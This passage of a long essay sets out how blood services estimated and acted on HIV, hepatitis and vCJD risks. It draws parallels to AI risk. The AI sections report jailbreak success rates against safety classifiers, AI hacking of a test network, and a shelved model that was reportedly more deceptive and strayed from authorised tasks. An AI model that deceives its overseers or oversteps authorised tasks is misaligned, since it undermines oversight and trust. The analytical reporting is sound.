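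The risk in those cities had probably been even higher a year or two earlier. *Pathogen Safety Issues Around the “Blood Scandals” 1995–2024* reproduces a reconstruction in which the risk fell steeply as blood banks turned away high-risk donors, before an antibody test existed.

The CDC says the risk of getting HIV from a transfusion was low even before blood was screened. That was true for a typical patient, because the great majority of donations were free of HIV. But hospitals gave so many transfusions that a low risk for each patient added up to more than 12,000 infections.

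Even if the estimate of one per million had been right, people with haemophilia would have faced a high risk. On a generous reading, the estimate meant that one donation in a million was infected. A pool of 20,000 donations would then have had a 2% chance of contamination. Someone who used concentrate from 50 such pools would have been exposed to a million donations, with a 63% chance that at least one was infected.

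### Keeping the estimate apart from the decision

The Institute of Medicine committee concluded that the blood banks had picked a rate "low enough to justify their reluctance to take further action", rather than simply miscalculating. A higher rate would have obliged them to question donors about their sex lives or pay for extra tests, and they expected either measure to drive donors away.

Joseph Bove, who chaired both the FDA's blood advisers and a blood bank committee on infections, spoke differently in public and in private. In December 1982 he told the advisers there was too little evidence to restrict donations from gay men. At about the same time, he reported to the blood banks' association that he had "little doubt" more transfusion cases would appear. He also wrote that the association should avoid doing anything that society or the courts might interpret as agreeing that blood spread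 AIDS.

Most of the distortion in risk estimates was probably less deliberate. The Institute of Medicine committee suspected that many of the people arguing about AIDS would have been surprised to hear that they were disputing costs and benefits. Because nobody knew the incubation period, a wide range of estimates was defensible, and people could settle on one that suited their plans without saying anything they knew to be false. According to *The Krever inquiry*, decision-makers should have worked out policies for a range of estimates instead of basing a single policy on the lowest.

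People who wanted action could be careless with numbers too. CDC scientists predicted that one surrogate test would catch 90% of donors with AIDS. The committee found no account from those years of how they had reached this figure, and other studies suggested 25 to 40%. In 1985 the CDC published a well-designed study that found the test would catch 62%. Neither side would accept the other's numbers, and an American Red Cross memo accused the CDC of needing "a major epidemic to justify its existence".

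The committee recommended separating risk assessment (estimating how likely and how serious a harm is) from risk management (deciding what to do about it). It thought that if the CDC had published numerical estimates, and the FDA and the blood banks had used them in a formal analysis, they might have reached different conclusions. It also recommended decision analysis, which involves listing the options, estimating the probability and value of each outcome, and comparing the totals. Officials should run the analysis over the full range of assumptions, including the worst, and mark which inputs are facts, best guesses or untested conventional wisdom.

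A small example shows what this would have changed. Suppose a test costs $12 per donation and removes 60% of infected donations. (The cost is the highest estimate the FDA's advisers received for one real test, and 60% is close to the CDC's 1985 result.) If one donation in a million is infected, the blood bank spends $20 million for each infected donation it catches. If one in a thousand is infected, it spends $20,000. A bank prepared to spend $1 million would want the test whenever more than one donation in 50,000 was infected. People would then only have to settle whether the risk was above or below that rate, which is much easier than settling its exact size. A full analysis would also count the healthy donors the test turned away.

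A formal analysis in 1983 would probably have started from far too few infections, because the CDC's data put the incubation period at 17 months or less. But the assumption would have been written down, and a sceptic could have set it to five or ten years and seen how the result changed. A separate assessor also needs the trust of both sides, which the CDC did not have. Some FDA officials doubted its scientific competence, and its scientists had already said publicly which precautions they wanted.

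### The vCJD forecasts

By the late 1990s, scientists had learned to look for hidden infections, and with vCJD they allowed for an enormous number of them. Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2002), in *The transmission dynamics of BSE and vCJD*, described how their group at Imperial College London made its forecasts. They started from back-calculation, a method that statisticians had developed for AIDS. The number of people who fall ill at time *u* depends on how many caught the disease at each earlier time *t*, and on the chance that the incubation period lasts exactly *u* − *t*:

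c(u) = ∫₀ᵘ f(u − t) I(t) dt

Here *c* is cases, *I* is new infections and *f* is the distribution of incubation periods. Anyone who knows two of these can solve for the third.

For BSE in cattle, the group knew the cases and had a fair idea of the incubation period. For vCJD, they had a few dozen cases and an estimate that about 750,000 infected cattle had entered the British food supply. They did not know how many people one infected animal could infect, or how long the disease took to appear. A small epidemic with a short incubation period and a huge epidemic with a long one would both begin with the same few dozen deaths. So the group simulated thousands of combinations of these two unknowns and kept those that fitted the cases so far.

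With data up to the end of 1997, the possible total by 2040 ranged from very few cases to over a million. Two more years of data lowered the upper end to about 140,000. Roy Anderson, who led the work, gave a range of 63 to 136,000 deaths, according to Prospect's *John Gummer feeding his daughter a burger became the iconic image*.

The upper bound fell for two reasons. Cases had not risen as fast as a very large epidemic would require, and the victims had stayed young, with a median age at death of 29. If older people had simply been taking longer to fall ill, the average age should have risen as their symptoms appeared. It did not, so older people had probably been less exposed or less susceptible, and the population at high risk was smaller than the group had feared. Tissue screening helped less. Pathologists found no sign of infection in 3,170 samples, mostly appendixes. This would have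 lowered the bound to 80,000 if the test could detect infection during the last three quarters of the incubation period, but would not have lowered it if the test worked only in the last half.

British cases peaked at 28 in 2000, according to AABB's *CJD and vCJD*. After the peak, forecasters could estimate the incubation period from the shape of the curve, which they could not do while cases were still rising. In May 2003 the Imperial group estimated an incubation period of 12.6 years and predicted 40 more deaths, with a worst case of 540 by 2080 (FoodNavigator, *vCJD research uncovers new findings*, 2003).

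The range of forecasts then widened again. Nearly everyone with vCJD had the same variant of one gene, which about 40% of people of European descent share, and earlier forecasts had covered only people with that variant. Garske and Ghani (2010), in *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, added infections through transfusion and people with the other variants, who might take longer to fall ill. They expected a later peak of about 11 cases a year, with a range of 1 to 65. Their median forecast was 390 future cases, with a range extending to 3,000.

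Almost none of these cases appeared. In *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*, Roberts, Riley and colleagues (2025) counted 178 British cases, with none since a death in 2016. They estimated a 48% chance that there will never be another and forecast 2.7 more on average. Their most pessimistic scenario produced 65, but it also predicted five or six cases between 2024 and 2026, and doctors had found none by September 2025. When they allowed a greater chance of very long incubation periods, the average forecast rose to 6.6.

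In surveys of stored appendixes, about one British sample in 2,000 to 4,000 contained the abnormal protein associated with vCJD, which would mean 15,000 to 30,000 people in a population of 60 million. These results are still hard to explain, because some of the positive samples came from before 1980 or from people born after 1996, when the danger from beef should have been small or absent. Nobody knows how many people with the protein, if any, could fall ill or pass on the disease.

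The upper bound from 1997 was more than 5,000 times the eventual total of 178, and the one from 2000 was more than 700 times. These were the largest epidemics that the data could not yet exclude, so it would be unfair to call them failed predictions. The blood banks' single figure had no range and was far too low, whereas the range of 63 to 136,000 did contain the eventual total. But such a wide range is of limited use to a minister, because it could justify almost any precaution at the top end and almost none at the bottom.

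Waiting for better data was also more dangerous with HIV than with vCJD. HIV was spreading among donors in 1983, so each month of delay meant more infections. By the time anyone forecast vCJD, the government had removed most of the danger from beef, and most of the people who would catch it that way already had. But a carrier without symptoms could still infect a patient through blood, which was a good reason to restrict donors before the forecasts had narrowed.

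### Measuring AI models that keep improving

People who assess AI models also work with figures that go out of date. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

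*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) describes a similar jump. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

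Test results lag behind the newest AI models much as AIDS cases lagged behind infections. A result describes one model at one time, and companies may have trained better ones by the time officials read it and act. If METR's trend holds, a six-month-old result understates the time horizon of the newest models by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about three. Testers can also miss abilities that a model already has, the closest equivalent to an infection without symptoms, because they have not found the right instructions or tools.

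The comparison fails in one important way, because the infections that doctors could not see in 1983 had already happened, whereas a company can still decide not to build or release the next model. A time horizon also doesn't measure danger, and doubling it does not double the chance of a disaster. Test conditions can also exaggerate the risk, since a real attacker would usually face more obstacles. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, no one was defending its network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

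Nobody has a count of catastrophic harm from AI, because no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe. That is some evidence that the risk is low, but not much. Four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the risk had been the same every year, four years without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual risk above 53%. And the years have not been alike, since the models of 2022 could do very little of what today's can. Back-calculation can't provide an estimate either, because it needs at least a few cases.

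The probabilities that people quote for AI catastrophe come from judgement. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe was 5%, but it was 10% when the question was reworded to mention humans losing control of AI.

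Ezra Karger and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 and reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments and hardly moved towards each other. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and their accuracy may not carry over to questions about the end of the century. The experts knew more about AI, but people who think it is dangerous may be more likely to study its risks.

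Both sets of numbers are older than most of the progress METR measured. More recent forecasts also vary, and they are mainly about how soon very capable AI will arrive, not how likely it is to cause harm. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its advances in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

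The Institute of Medicine committee's diagnosis applies here because the estimates are so far apart. A company that wants to release a model can cite 0.38%, and a campaigner who wants to stop it can cite 10%, both from respectable sources. Separation helps most where there is something to measure. The AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell, said its result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of the two models' hacking ability. For catastrophe, where no such check exists, it makes more sense to work out how high the risk would have to be for a given precaution to be worthwhile, as the blood banks could have done with their $12 test. Better isolation of agents under test is a small enough burden to be worthwhile even at 0.38%. A long halt to training is a far larger burden, and people who accept the superforecasters' figure could reasonably reject it while people who accept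 the researchers' figure support it.

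## Choosing a precaution that only partly works

In 1983 nobody could test blood for the cause of AIDS, and no test for non-A non-B hepatitis existed until 1989. Blood services and doctors could have lowered the risk by using products from fewer donors, giving less treatment, excluding the donors most likely to be infected, or testing for something that often accompanied infection. None of these measures would have stopped every infection, and opponents often gave that as a reason to reject them.

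### Fewer donors and less treatment

Returning to cryoprecipitate would have greatly reduced the number of donors each patient was exposed to. Suppose that one donor in 10,000 was infected and that a patient needed 100 treatments a year. If each dose of cryoprecipitate came from five donors, the patient would receive material from 500 donations a year, with about a 5% chance that at least one was infected. A single batch of concentrate from 20,000 donors would have an 86% chance of including an infected donation. Over ten years the risk from cryoprecipitate would reach about 39%, so switching would have been useful mainly as a temporary measure until manufacturers could make concentrate safe.

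Going back to cryoprecipitate meant a return to freezers, slow infusions and hours in hospital. In January 1983 American blood banks told their members to prepare for more requests for it. But the Institute of Medicine reported that haemophilia doctors and the National Hemophilia Foundation, the American patients' charity, were worried about shortages of concentrate and preferred a message of "let's not panic". In Britain, Lane was also protecting the supply of concentrate.

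Doctors could also have reduced the risk from concentrate by using it differently. The Infected Blood Inquiry lists several ways, including postponing non-urgent surgery, giving up preventive injections and using DDAVP, a drug that raises some patients' own factor VIII. Another was batch dedication, which means keeping each patient on the same batch for as long as possible. If each batch has a 45% chance of contamination, a patient who uses four batches a year has a 91% chance of receiving a contaminated one, compared with 45% for a patient who uses only one. Batch dedication requires little more than careful stock-keeping.

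For hospital patients, treating less meant giving fewer transfusions. In 1949, guidance from the British Ministry of Health warned doctors, in bold type, to give plasma only when the benefit outweighed the risk of jaundice. The 1954 edition dropped the warning without explanation. Doctors went on "topping up" women with a unit or two of blood after labour, which was against the guidelines and did not work. For surgical patients, doctors could often have reduced the need for donated blood by giving iron tablets beforehand, or by collecting and returning the patient's own blood during the operation.

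Many doctors kept to their habits, although nobody in authority refused to reduce transfusions. In 1984 experts recommended that hospitals set up committees to oversee the use of blood, and ten years later fewer than half the hospitals in England and Wales had one. The Department of Health and Social Care told the Infected Blood Inquiry that transfusion was a matter for individual clinicians. Langstaff replied that the Chief Medical Officers could have written to doctors about overuse without dictating to anyone.

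Audits still find that 20 to 30% of transfusions in major specialties fall outside national guidance. If doctors had given a fifth fewer transfusions between 1970 and 1991, and infections had fallen in proportion, about 5,400 fewer people would have caught hepatitis C. The real figure could be lower, because some patients would still have caught it from the blood they did need. But unlike a test, giving less blood also protects patients from undiscovered viruses.

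### Asking donors to stay away

The American plasma companies were the first to question donors about AIDS. In December 1982 Alpha Therapeutics began turning away anyone who had been in Haiti or had injected drugs, and any man who had had sex with another man. Its competitors soon did something similar. The Institute of Medicine committee thought they might have been worried about lawsuits and about looking less safe than Alpha.

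In January 1983 the blood banks, which depended on volunteers, refused to ask donors about their sexual preference, calling such questions "inappropriate". They expected the questions to offend donors, produce unreliable answers and perhaps provoke some gay men into donating out of spite. Gay organisations objected that the questions were discriminatory and invaded privacy. These were serious concerns when being identified as gay could do someone great harm. But blood banks were already excluding prisoners, who had a lower rate of hepatitis B than gay men.

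Some blood banks took a middle course. The Greater New York Blood Program let donors confidentially mark their blood for research only, and 1.4% did. About 12% of this group had antibodies to hepatitis B, compared with 6% of donors who allowed hospitals to use their blood. The form therefore identified people at higher risk without anyone having to answer a question aloud, though it depended on donors recognising their own risk.

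British transfusion directors considered the same problem in May 1983. They decided against questioning donors at sessions or ending sessions in high-risk areas, and chose a leaflet instead. BBC News' *Infected blood inquiry* reports a recommendation to produce it within six weeks, but it did not appear until 1 September. According to a letter from July, most directors wanted to approach donors "at the lowest key possible", and so were unwilling to hand the leaflet to everyone who came to give blood. But at least one doctor in the service, A. K. Collins, wrote that he and his colleagues wanted it available to all donors.

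The leaflet asked gay men with "many different partners" not to donate, along with drug addicts and the sexual contacts of people with AIDS. Each reader had to decide how many partners counted as many. A gay man with only a few partners, one of them infected, could reasonably conclude that the leaflet did not apply to him.

Each regional centre also chose how to distribute the leaflet. Wessex, in southern England, sent it out with donors' appointment cards until February 1984, then left copies at sessions for people to pick up. The centre used 71,700 leaflets and judged that they had no effect on attendance. This suggests that the directors need not have worried about frightening donors away, but it does not show that the donors the leaflet was meant to deter stayed away.

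By late 1984 the directors themselves were angry about the lack of information for donors. The second leaflet, dated January 1985 and issued in February, was much clearer. The Infected Blood Inquiry quotes its instruction that "Donors in the risk groups must not give blood". In September 1985 a third version told gay and bisexual men not to come to donor sessions.

### The Wessex donor

One man's donations show the harm that the weak leaflet may have failed to prevent. The Infected Blood Inquiry's *Presentation by Counsel to the Inquiry on Wessex Regional Transfusion Centre* describes a gay man who gave blood in Bournemouth in September 1983, March 1984 and September 1984. He received the first leaflet in early 1984, but nobody knows whether he read it. Days after his last donation he went into hospital with signs of AIDS, and he died that November.

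Two patients who had received his blood, one from each of the first two donations, later tested positive for HIV antibodies. The plasma from March went into a pool of about 7,000 donations, from which the main English laboratory made a batch of factor VIII numbered HL3186. Doctors gave it to 29 patients in Wessex and nine in Cardiff. Eight of the 38 were in the care of Treloar's. Some of them caught HIV, but investigators never established how many caught it from this batch, because patients had often also used other contaminated concentrate and follow-up was incomplete.

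A firmer leaflet might have kept him away in March, though it would have come too late for the patient who received his blood in September 1983. Direct questions might also have worked, since he told hospital staff that he had had sex with men, but he might not have said so at a public donor session.

Another partial measure was to store plasma before use. Terry Snape of the English laboratory concluded that three months of storage would almost certainly have kept the batch from patients, and that six months would have let the laboratory remove the donation before pooling. Storage required more freezers but did not depend on donors being honest. However, it worked only if the donor fell ill during those months, and few people with HIV do.

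### Testing for something else

A surrogate test looks for something that often accompanies an infection. For AIDS, the main candidate was anti-HBc, an antibody that people make after catching hepatitis B, which spreads in the same ways.

From July 1983, Stanford University's blood bank used a different marker, the ratio of two kinds of white blood cell, which is abnormally low in people with AIDS. Over two years it screened 33,831 donations and discarded 586. When an HIV test became available, researchers tested stored samples and found that about 11 of the 586 were infected. Each donation usually went to three patients, so the screening may have protected about 33 people. Stanford discarded about 52 uninfected donations for each infected one. Other blood banks argued that they lacked the equipment. That was a fair objection to Stanford's test, but it did not apply to the simpler anti-HBc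 test.

In December 1983 an FDA official, Dennis Donohue, recommended anti-HBc testing for plasma. Manufacturers proposed a task force to study the idea, and Donohue reluctantly agreed. An internal memo from the manufacturer Cutter Biological called the task force "a delaying tactic". Meanwhile, Cutter's executives recommended that the company start testing as fast as possible, without telling its competitors, to gain a market advantage.

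The task force split over anti-HBc testing. The majority said it would exclude 6 to 7% of whole-blood donors and about 15% of plasma donors, most of them uninfected. Some also feared losing donors from ethnic groups in which the antibody was common and rare blood types were needed. The minority answered that the test would identify many high-risk donors and also reduce non-A non-B hepatitis.

### When a 60% test is worth using

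If 500 of a million donations are infected, a test that catches 60% of infected donations and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones will stop 300 infected donations and miss 200. It will also reject about 50,000 sound donations, or about 167 for each infected one it stops.

If *p* is the proportion of donations that are infected, *s* the proportion of those that the test catches and *f* the proportion of sound donations it rejects, then the number of sound donations lost per infected donation stopped is *f*(1 − *p*) / (*sp*). How common the infection is matters enormously:

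| Infected donations per million | Stopped | Missed | Sound donations discarded | Discarded per infection stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 20 | about 50,000 | 1,667 |
| 500 | 300 | 200 | about 50,000 | 167 |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | about 50,000 | 17 |

The 200 missed donations are not a reason to reject the test, because hospitals would have used them without it too. Discarding 50,000 donations may be a reason, but if the blood service can replace them, the cost is mostly money. At $12 a test and an assumed $100 to replace each discarded donation, the total is $17 million, or about $57,000 for each infected donation stopped, which is cheap if the infection is usually fatal.

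If the service can't replace the discarded donations, patients may die for lack of blood. Suppose each infected donation would eventually kill one person. The test then does more harm than good if the shortage kills more than 300 people, or one for every 167 donations discarded. That is conceivable in a region already short of blood, but unlikely where hospitals can postpone operations and appeal for donors.

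Blood banks also argued that a test would attract high-risk people who wanted to know whether they were infected. This could happen, but the effect would have to be large to cancel the benefit. If the test missed 40% of infected donations, the number of infected donors would have to rise from 500 to 1,250 before as many infected donations got through as with no test.

### Three countries and two hepatitis tests

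There were two surrogate tests for non-A non-B hepatitis. One was anti-HBc again, and the other measured ALT, an enzyme that leaks into the blood when liver cells are damaged. Obesity and heavy drinking also raise ALT, so many donors with high levels had no infection.

The evidence came from American studies that followed patients after transfusions. One tracked 1,513 recipients between 1974 and 1979 and found that 10% developed non-A non-B hepatitis. Its researchers estimated in 1981 that discarding the 3% of donations with the highest ALT would have prevented about 40% of these cases. A smaller National Institutes of Health (NIH) study of 283 patients who had open-heart surgery put the figure at about 30%. Later analyses found that anti-HBc testing would prevent roughly a third of cases, and that the two tests mostly flagged different donors, so using both would catch more.

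These were predictions, since nobody had run a trial in which some patients received screened blood and others did not. But by 1986 doctors knew that 10 to 20% of biopsied patients with chronic disease had cirrhosis. NIH researchers calculated that preventing a third of cases would spare Americans 50,000 cases of hepatitis and 2,500 of cirrhosis a year. In February 1986 the FDA's advisers backed both tests, and American blood banks introduced them over the next two years.

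In Britain, Brian McClelland, director of the Edinburgh transfusion centre, proposed a study in June 1981. His colleagues suggested first testing stored samples from an earlier study. They did not learn until 1983 that a power failure had spoiled many of the samples and that the duplicates had been thrown away. McClelland's revised proposal would have cost £63,000, but nobody funded it. Attention then turned to AIDS, and the working party did not meet for three years.

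When the working party met again in November 1986, its chair, Harold Gunson, had estimated that transfusions caused 22,500 cases of hepatitis a year in the UK and that surrogate tests might prevent 6,750 to 9,000 of them. The working party decided that American results did not apply to Britain and that it needed British data. It planned a study to measure how many donors would fail the tests, but the study did not follow the patients who received their blood, so it could not show whether the tests prevented hepatitis. The government agreed to fund it in April 1988, less than two weeks before Chiron announced the discovery of the hepatitis C virus. In November 1989 government advisers concluded that there was no case for surrogate tests.

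Opponents of testing often relied on research by Brian Dow, a scientist in Glasgow, who had found only about three reported cases a year in the west of Scotland. Counting reported cases was as misleading as it had been for AIDS. Dow wrote in 1987 that 99% of cases never reached the transfusion centres. Scotland's transfusion directors argued that year that testing was "irrational, perhaps, but inescapable", and that the results of a proper study would come three or four years too late.

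The Canadian Red Cross also chose to study surrogate tests before using them, according to an Australian parliamentary committee's review of Krever's findings. The study began in September 1989, and a specific test became available within a year, before the study had finished. The study later showed that surrogate tests would have greatly reduced hepatitis from transfusions. Krever concluded that the Red Cross should have accepted the American estimates, because it had no evidence that Canada's infection rate was different. A later study in Toronto put the rate at 9.2%, close to the American figure.

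The Australian committee defended its country's refusal by arguing that only 1.7% of Australian patients developed hepatitis after a transfusion. This is a much better argument than demanding proof, because a test that is worthwhile where infection is common may not be where it is rare, as the table shows.

It is also the best defence of the British decision. Gunson's estimate was probably far too high, since the Infected Blood Inquiry's figure of 26,800 infections between 1970 and 1991 averages about 1,200 a year. The British study found that the two tests together would have rejected nearly 4% of donors, or about 88,000 of the 2.3 million donations a year. If the tests had prevented a third of infections, Britain would have lost about 12 donations per infection prevented on Gunson's estimate, and more than 200 on the inquiry's.

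That weakens the case, but the tests would probably still have been worthwhile. About 15% of British donors left and were replaced every year anyway, and in a 2001 court case Mr Justice Burton found little sign that any country had run short of blood after introducing the tests. The figures produced by Gunson, the directors' leader, supported testing, so a lower estimate was not why the directors rejected it. Langstaff concluded that Britain should have started testing by mid-1986, or January 1987 at the latest.

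### All or nothing

Both inquiries traced these refusals to the mistake of rejecting a measure because it would not solve the whole problem. Langstaff criticised officials for "making the best the enemy of the merely good". The Institute of Medicine committee, under the heading "Risk Reduction Versus Zero Risk", wrote that people who look for a complete solution may pass over a less effective one that is certain to reduce illness. The committee recommended using any partly effective test with minimal risks unless the test was certain to become redundant before it could do any good.

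British blood services had earlier been willing to use a precaution that only partly worked. In 1972 they introduced a hepatitis B test that they knew would catch fewer than half of infected donations.

Their objections to surrogate tests went beyond the tests' imperfection. Marcela Contreras and John Barbara of the North London centre argued in 1987 that nobody had proved the tests would help British patients. Other doctors pointed out that obesity and drinking explained about 82% of high ALT results, so the service would alarm thousands of healthy people. Langstaff answered that staff could truthfully tell donors that a high result has many causes. He may have been too optimistic about how people react to such news, but a worrying conversation does much less harm than cirrhosis. Contreras later accepted that her position had risked leaving patients to catch hepatitis while the research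 continued.

Cost was not the only obstacle to screening. According to a Scottish official's note, Gunson said in 1986 that he would not advise it even if it were free.

### Partial safeguards on AI models

AI companies have recently taken several partial measures without proof that their models would cause serious harm. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are meant to stop people using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to make its weights harder to steal. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but could no longer rule it out.

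The main protection against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Like a surrogate test, they look for signs of a dangerous request and sometimes block a harmless one. Anthropic reported on an earlier version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Of 10,000 attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden answers, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. They also made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and use about 24% more computing power.

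In a million ordinary requests, that is about 3,800 wrongful refusals. Most of them leave someone without an answer, which is far less serious than losing a unit of blood, so the classifiers could be worthwhile even if dangerous requests are extremely rare. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic can ban accounts, so this calculation shows only that 4.4% should not be read as the remaining risk. The safeguards also do little to prevent other kinds of misuse.

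Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from its model's training data to limit what the model knew, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. Even with the precaution, the new model is therefore much better at hacking than the old one.

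The filtering was still probably worth doing. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on one general index, so Moonshot does not seem to have sacrificed much ability elsewhere. The bigger decision was to publish the weights in November. Anyone who has them can train the model on the missing material, so the lower score is not a reason to think that publication was safe.

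OpenAI took a more drastic step in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned release. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI acted because the model failed its standards, without needing proof that it would hurt anyone.

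Shelving the model kept it away from customers entirely, which no filter can do. It did not affect the models OpenAI had already released, and would not by itself stop the company from using the shelved one internally. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That model and the older GPT-6 Astra were the two that broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest network, so withholding the version between them had done little to reduce the risk from hacking.

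## Carrying a remedy through once it exists

Blood services at first had only partial measures against HIV, but by the spring of 1985 they could inactivate the virus in concentrate by heating it and find most infected donations with a new antibody test. Hospitals in several countries still kept using untested blood and unheated concentrate for months. Five years later, countries also introduced hepatitis C testing unevenly, and Britain took longer still.

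### When each country began testing

The HIV dates below come from *International Responses to the Risk of HIV in the Blood Supply* (1997), the part of Krever's report that covers other countries. Most of the hepatitis C dates come from a timetable in a 2001 English court judgment, which the Infected Blood Inquiry reproduced.

| Country | HIV testing | Hepatitis C testing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May 1985 | May 1990 |
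| Australia | May 1985 | February 1990 |
| Netherlands | June 1985 | May 1990 in Amsterdam, compulsory from April 1991 |
| France | August 1985 | March 1990 |
| Germany | October 1985 | By July 1990 |
| United Kingdom | October 1985 | September 1991 |
| Canada | November 1985 | June 1990 |
| Japan | March 1986 | November 1989 |

Japan was the last of the eight countries to test for HIV and the first to test for hepatitis C, so a country that was slow the first time was not bound to be slow again. Britain was five months behind the leaders with HIV and 22 months behind with hepatitis C.

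Britain's delay in screening donated blood for hepatitis C did far more harm than its delay in screening for HIV. Nobody has a good estimate of how many people caught HIV because of the delay, but the number is probably small, since transfusions infected only 80 to 100 people there with HIV in all, and the transfusion service had begun heating its own factor VIII in April 1985.

### Britain's search for the best test

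London researchers Richard Tedder and Robin Weiss had a working HIV test by the summer of 1984. In July a DHSS official wrote that screening needed "top priority", and in November an expert group agreed unanimously that the blood service must test every donor as soon as possible. Kenneth Clarke, the health minister, at first thought £2 million was too much to spend "when there were so few AIDS cases", but he approved testing in principle in January 1985.

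The two researchers' laboratories could not make enough kits for the whole country, so the pharmaceutical company Wellcome took on production. British transfusion centres already used a radioactive test for hepatitis B, and officials wanted an HIV test of the same type because staff would know how to run it. But Wellcome planned an enzyme-based version, like the American tests. That removed the main reason for waiting for the British test, and officials were slow to notice.

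On 16 January 1985 the DHSS decided to evaluate all the commercial tests before recommending any. It had some reason to be careful, because American results published in February showed that the tests would wrongly flag many healthy donors. But officials took about five months to write a plan and get the first kits into the laboratory. In March, two weeks after the FDA licensed the first American test, Alison Smithies, a DHSS medical officer, told transfusion directors that delay was in the interest of the service as a whole. The evaluators reported on 30 July, and testing began on 14 October without the planned field trials.

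Two doctors had wanted to start sooner. In January Brian McClelland told Wellcome that his Edinburgh centre would use an imperfect test in the meantime. In May Arthur Bloom, who had been reassuring about AIDS in 1983, urged the DHSS to introduce one or more of the American tests at once. He suggested throwing away every positive donation and dealing with confirmation and counselling later. Langstaff found this argument compelling. A bad drug can injure the patient who takes it, whereas a bad blood test wastes donations and frightens donors. Frightening donors was a real harm, but a letter in *The Lancet* had already reported in March that a second, confirmatory test prevented this in California.

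The hepatitis C decision took longer. Chiron's scientists published their test in April 1989. In November a government advisory committee agreed to support general screening if the FDA approved the test and British pilot trials went smoothly. The pilots had succeeded by January 1990, and the FDA approved the test on 2 May. In July the committee accepted screening in principle but asked for a study comparing Chiron's test with a rival from Abbott, an American manufacturer. It next met more than four months later, in November, when it called for screening "as soon as practicable" and again set no date. The expected start then slipped from April 1991 to July and then to September while the service evaluated newer versions of the tests.

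Opponents of rapid testing had a reasonable argument about cost. In 1988 Marcela Contreras and John Barbara wrote to an American researcher that Britain should not spend millions to prevent a relatively small number of cases. British donors did carry the virus much less often than American ones. But according to the Infected Blood Inquiry, most of the countries that began testing earlier had infection rates similar to Britain's.

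Huw Lloyd, who ran the Newcastle centre, started testing on his own in April 1991. That summer Jean-Pierre Allain of the Cambridge centre proposed using the last two months before the national start to study infections in patients who received untested blood. Jean Harrison, the director of another centre, refused to take part. She wrote that an infected patient would find out that the service could have tested the blood, and would have some justification for calling a solicitor. Allain asked why she did not start testing immediately. She replied that she lacked the money, equipment and trained staff.

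### The 2001 judgment

In *A and Others v National Blood Authority*, people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions sued under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes a producer liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Mr Justice Burton held that infected blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect it to be free of infection. He therefore did not need to find anyone negligent, but he examined when testing should have begun.

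The blood authority conceded that it could have started screening donors by April 1991. Burton put the date at March 1990. The service had known about the test since the spring of 1989, and the American authorities had allowed its export by the end of that year, so British scientists could have evaluated it without waiting for the FDA. The service could also have planned staffing and counselling in advance. Harold Gunson, then its director, accepted that the lack of planning was "obviously not satisfactory" and that, in retrospect, screening should have started early in 1990. Langstaff, who had seen far more documents than Burton, reached the same date as he had. He considered the decision to compare tests before using either "indefensible", because the service could have compared them while it screened donors.

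Screening began about 18 months after Burton's date. A 1991 article that the Infected Blood Inquiry cites estimated that screening would prevent 2,500 to 5,000 cases of hepatitis a year, or 3,750 to 7,500 over the delay. The inquiry's own average of 1,200 infections a year implies about 1,800. The lower figure is probably closer, because the average comes from statisticians who knew how common the virus had turned out to be, but it could still be too high if donors had become safer by 1990.

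### Plasma collected under the old rules

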